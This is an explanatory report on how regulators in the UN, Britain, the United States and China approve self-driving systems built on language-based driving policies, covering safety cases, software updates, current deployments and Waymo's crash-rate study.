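In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The rules don't cover driver assistance. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on the same requirements under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such provision.

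The version under the 1958 agreement is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) lists it as draft Regulation No. 185, received on 28 July, which will count as adopted after six months unless countries object. Officials expected it to take effect in January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country must still bring the rules into its own law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, a country that finds it cannot do so must report why.

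Manufacturers must submit a safety case and have an audited system for managing safety. They must also show that their test methods are credible. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, this credibility requirement covers track and road tests as well as simulation. This is useful because a road test in light traffic can be as unrepresentative as a poor simulator. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

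A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The argument for this approach is that no fixed list of tests can cover everything a driverless car will meet, and a manufacturer could train a policy to pass a published list. However, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case, and mutual recognition would then let a manufacturer choose the more lenient authority.

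Guidance should reduce such differences, but much of it is unfinished:

- Countries may adopt a document on how to interpret the rules in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).
- The European Commission has proposed that an authority's confirmatory tests could be virtual, as long as they stay within the scope of the simulation tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) summarises the text.
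- A UN workshop on virtual testing in vehicle regulations generally left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unresolved, GlobalAutoRegs reports.
- A separate UN group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027, also according to GlobalAutoRegs.

In October 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments that covers open-loop and closed-loop testing (ISO, 2026). It assesses the environment as a whole and does not apply to individual simulation models. Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation FIA called the UN rules on automated driving systems the beginning of a framework, not a definitive validation of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

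### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The Act leaves details, such as how much simulation evidence is acceptable, to later regulations. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

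The United States has no federal approval step for a driving policy. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which were written mostly for equipment such as brakes and airbags. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The reports do not include the total distance each fleet has driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

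States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and their rules vary. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. A robotaxi with a new model may therefore need several permits in one state, even though the developer can release the same model to customers across the country for driver assistance without prior approval.

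China helped write the UN rules and is preparing a mandatory national standard based on them. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will have more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Level 3 systems drive by themselves but may ask a person to take over, while Level 4 systems need no such person within their operational design domain. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported in June that the draft was complete and awaiting approval. The draft adds standardised test scenarios and measures against misuse and excessive trust. Standard scenarios make manufacturers easier to compare, but developers can tune a policy to them, as some have done with research benchmarks.

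### When an update invalidates the evidence

A safety case describes a particular version of the software, but developers of language-based policies can train a new adapter in days. The EU regulation requires an identification number for the software that matters to the approval, and the car's record of a safety-relevant event must show which software was running. Under the general EU type-approval rules, a manufacturer must report changes to an approved system to the authority, which decides whether to require new tests. Britain's Act makes a named company responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet the self-driving test, including after an update.

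These rules provide a procedure, but they do not specify how much a neural network can change before earlier test results are no longer valid. The UN had not settled this question by May 2026, when GlobalAutoRegs listed "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for further work.

The number of changed weights would be a poor threshold. One of the small adapters tested on a Japanese planner more than doubled collisions when another vehicle cut in, but caused no change in the ordinary safety test. A better approach is to ask which claims in the safety case the new adapter could affect:

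- Tests of the sensors and brakes remain valid, because the adapter does not change them.
- An analysis of the separate safety check remains valid if the check works with any policy. The developer still has to measure how often it now intervenes and how the car drives when it does.
- Timing results remain valid only if the new model's outputs are no longer than before.
- Evidence that the simulator is accurate needs another look if the new policy drives differently. A reconstructed scene may be reliable within 4 m of the recorded path, for example, and a bolder policy may leave that area more often.
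- Closed-loop results, tests of passenger instructions and miles on the road all describe the old policy.

Updating a driving model can weaken the evidence that it is safe, because the old version's miles may not count toward the new one. Suppose the old version drove 10 million miles and the new one has driven 200,000, both without a serious crash. If the developer can justify counting all the miles together, the 95% upper bound on the serious crash rate is one per 3.4 million miles. If only the new miles count, it is one per 67,000.

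Simulation is particularly useful for testing updates, because a developer can run the old and new versions through the same scenes and compare their behaviour. This comparison would not find every new fault, so the developer can then release the update to a few cars before the rest.

ifanr's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026) reports that the Chinese car maker XPeng will send a distilled version of its driving model to cars with older computers from December 2026. The distilled version is a different policy, so the larger model's record is only indirect evidence that the distilled version is safe.

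### Where language-based driving systems are in use

Driving policies built on language models are most commonly used for driver assistance. XPeng's customers drive with its second-generation vision-language-action (VLA) model, and the company reports that assisted driving made up more than half of the distance covered in the first month of its full release, though this figure doesn't measure safety. XPeng has also tested the system in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and plans its first deliveries outside China in the first half of 2027. Li Auto began supplying its own VLA-based assistance to customers in 2025. The human driver remains responsible in both companies' cars.

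A system labeled "VLA" (vision-language-action) does not necessarily use a language model to make driving decisions. When XPeng presented its second-generation model in November 2025, it said it had removed the step that translates images into language before the model chooses an action. Results for that model may therefore be weak evidence about systems that reason in text.

XPeng is also the closest of these companies to a driverless service built on a VLA. By late November 2026, it had begun carrying passengers in robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat, and it planned a demonstration service in some areas by the end of the year. The robotaxis may still have had an employee elsewhere in the car or a remote assistant. ifanr reports that XPeng took eight months to move from tests with a person in the driver's seat to tests without one, but gives no crash or intervention rates.

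Waymo runs the best-known driverless service and plans to carry passengers in Madrid in 2027, according to El Español's *Bolt entra en la guerra del taxi autónomo en Madrid* (2026). Waymo's vision-language model only supplies hints to the planner.

The ride-hailing company Bolt (2026) has chosen NVIDIA's Alpamayo Stack for a European fleet of at least 25,000 Lucid cars. The software combines a reasoning model with conventional perception and planning, so the language model would not drive alone. The programme is to start in Madrid in 2027, subject to approval. UA.News' *Bolt selects Nvidia software for 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe* reports that the cars will at first run without passengers to collect data for developing and validating the system. The plan provides no evidence yet about driverless operation. Under the EU's small-series limit, registering 25,000 cars of one type would take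 almost 17 years, so the plan depends on changes to the rules.

Lucid's cars for Uber belong to a separate programme and use software from Nuro. Automotive World's *Lucid, Nuro, and Uber partner on next-generation autonomous robotaxi program* describes the software as an end-to-end AI model with safeguards. Nuro planned to build its safety case from simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving on public roads, the same combination regulators ask for.

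### The crash record of a driverless fleet

Waymo has driven enough miles without human drivers for researchers to measure its rate of injury crashes. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. They took the crashes from reports to NHTSA and the mileage from the company, and compared Waymo's vehicles with human-driven vehicles of similar types on similar roads in the same areas.

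Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in three categories: those that caused any injury, those that set off an airbag and those suspected to have caused a serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more frequent for Waymo's cars.

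These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Waymo's researchers chose the method, although outsiders can check the crash reports. Human drivers do not report every minor injury crash, so the researchers had to estimate the missing ones. Waymo's cars are also newer and better maintained than the average car, which may explain part of the advantage. The results do not apply to other companies' vehicles, or to roads and weather outside Waymo's service at the time.

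The study could not determine whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because human drivers would be expected to have about 0.6 fatal outcomes in 56.7 million miles at the US average rate. A fleet with a low injury rate can also have a specific fault, as the federal investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses shows.

The study provides almost no information about the language-model component. It measures the combined effect of the sensors, planner, safety checks, remote assistance and choice of where to operate, and does not compare cars with and without the vision-language model. If that model helps mainly in rare situations, such as a burning vehicle beside the road, its effect on the overall crash rate could be too small to detect even over hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo could learn more by replaying such situations from its logs with the model's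 hints switched on and off, and testing the cases where the car's behaviour changes.
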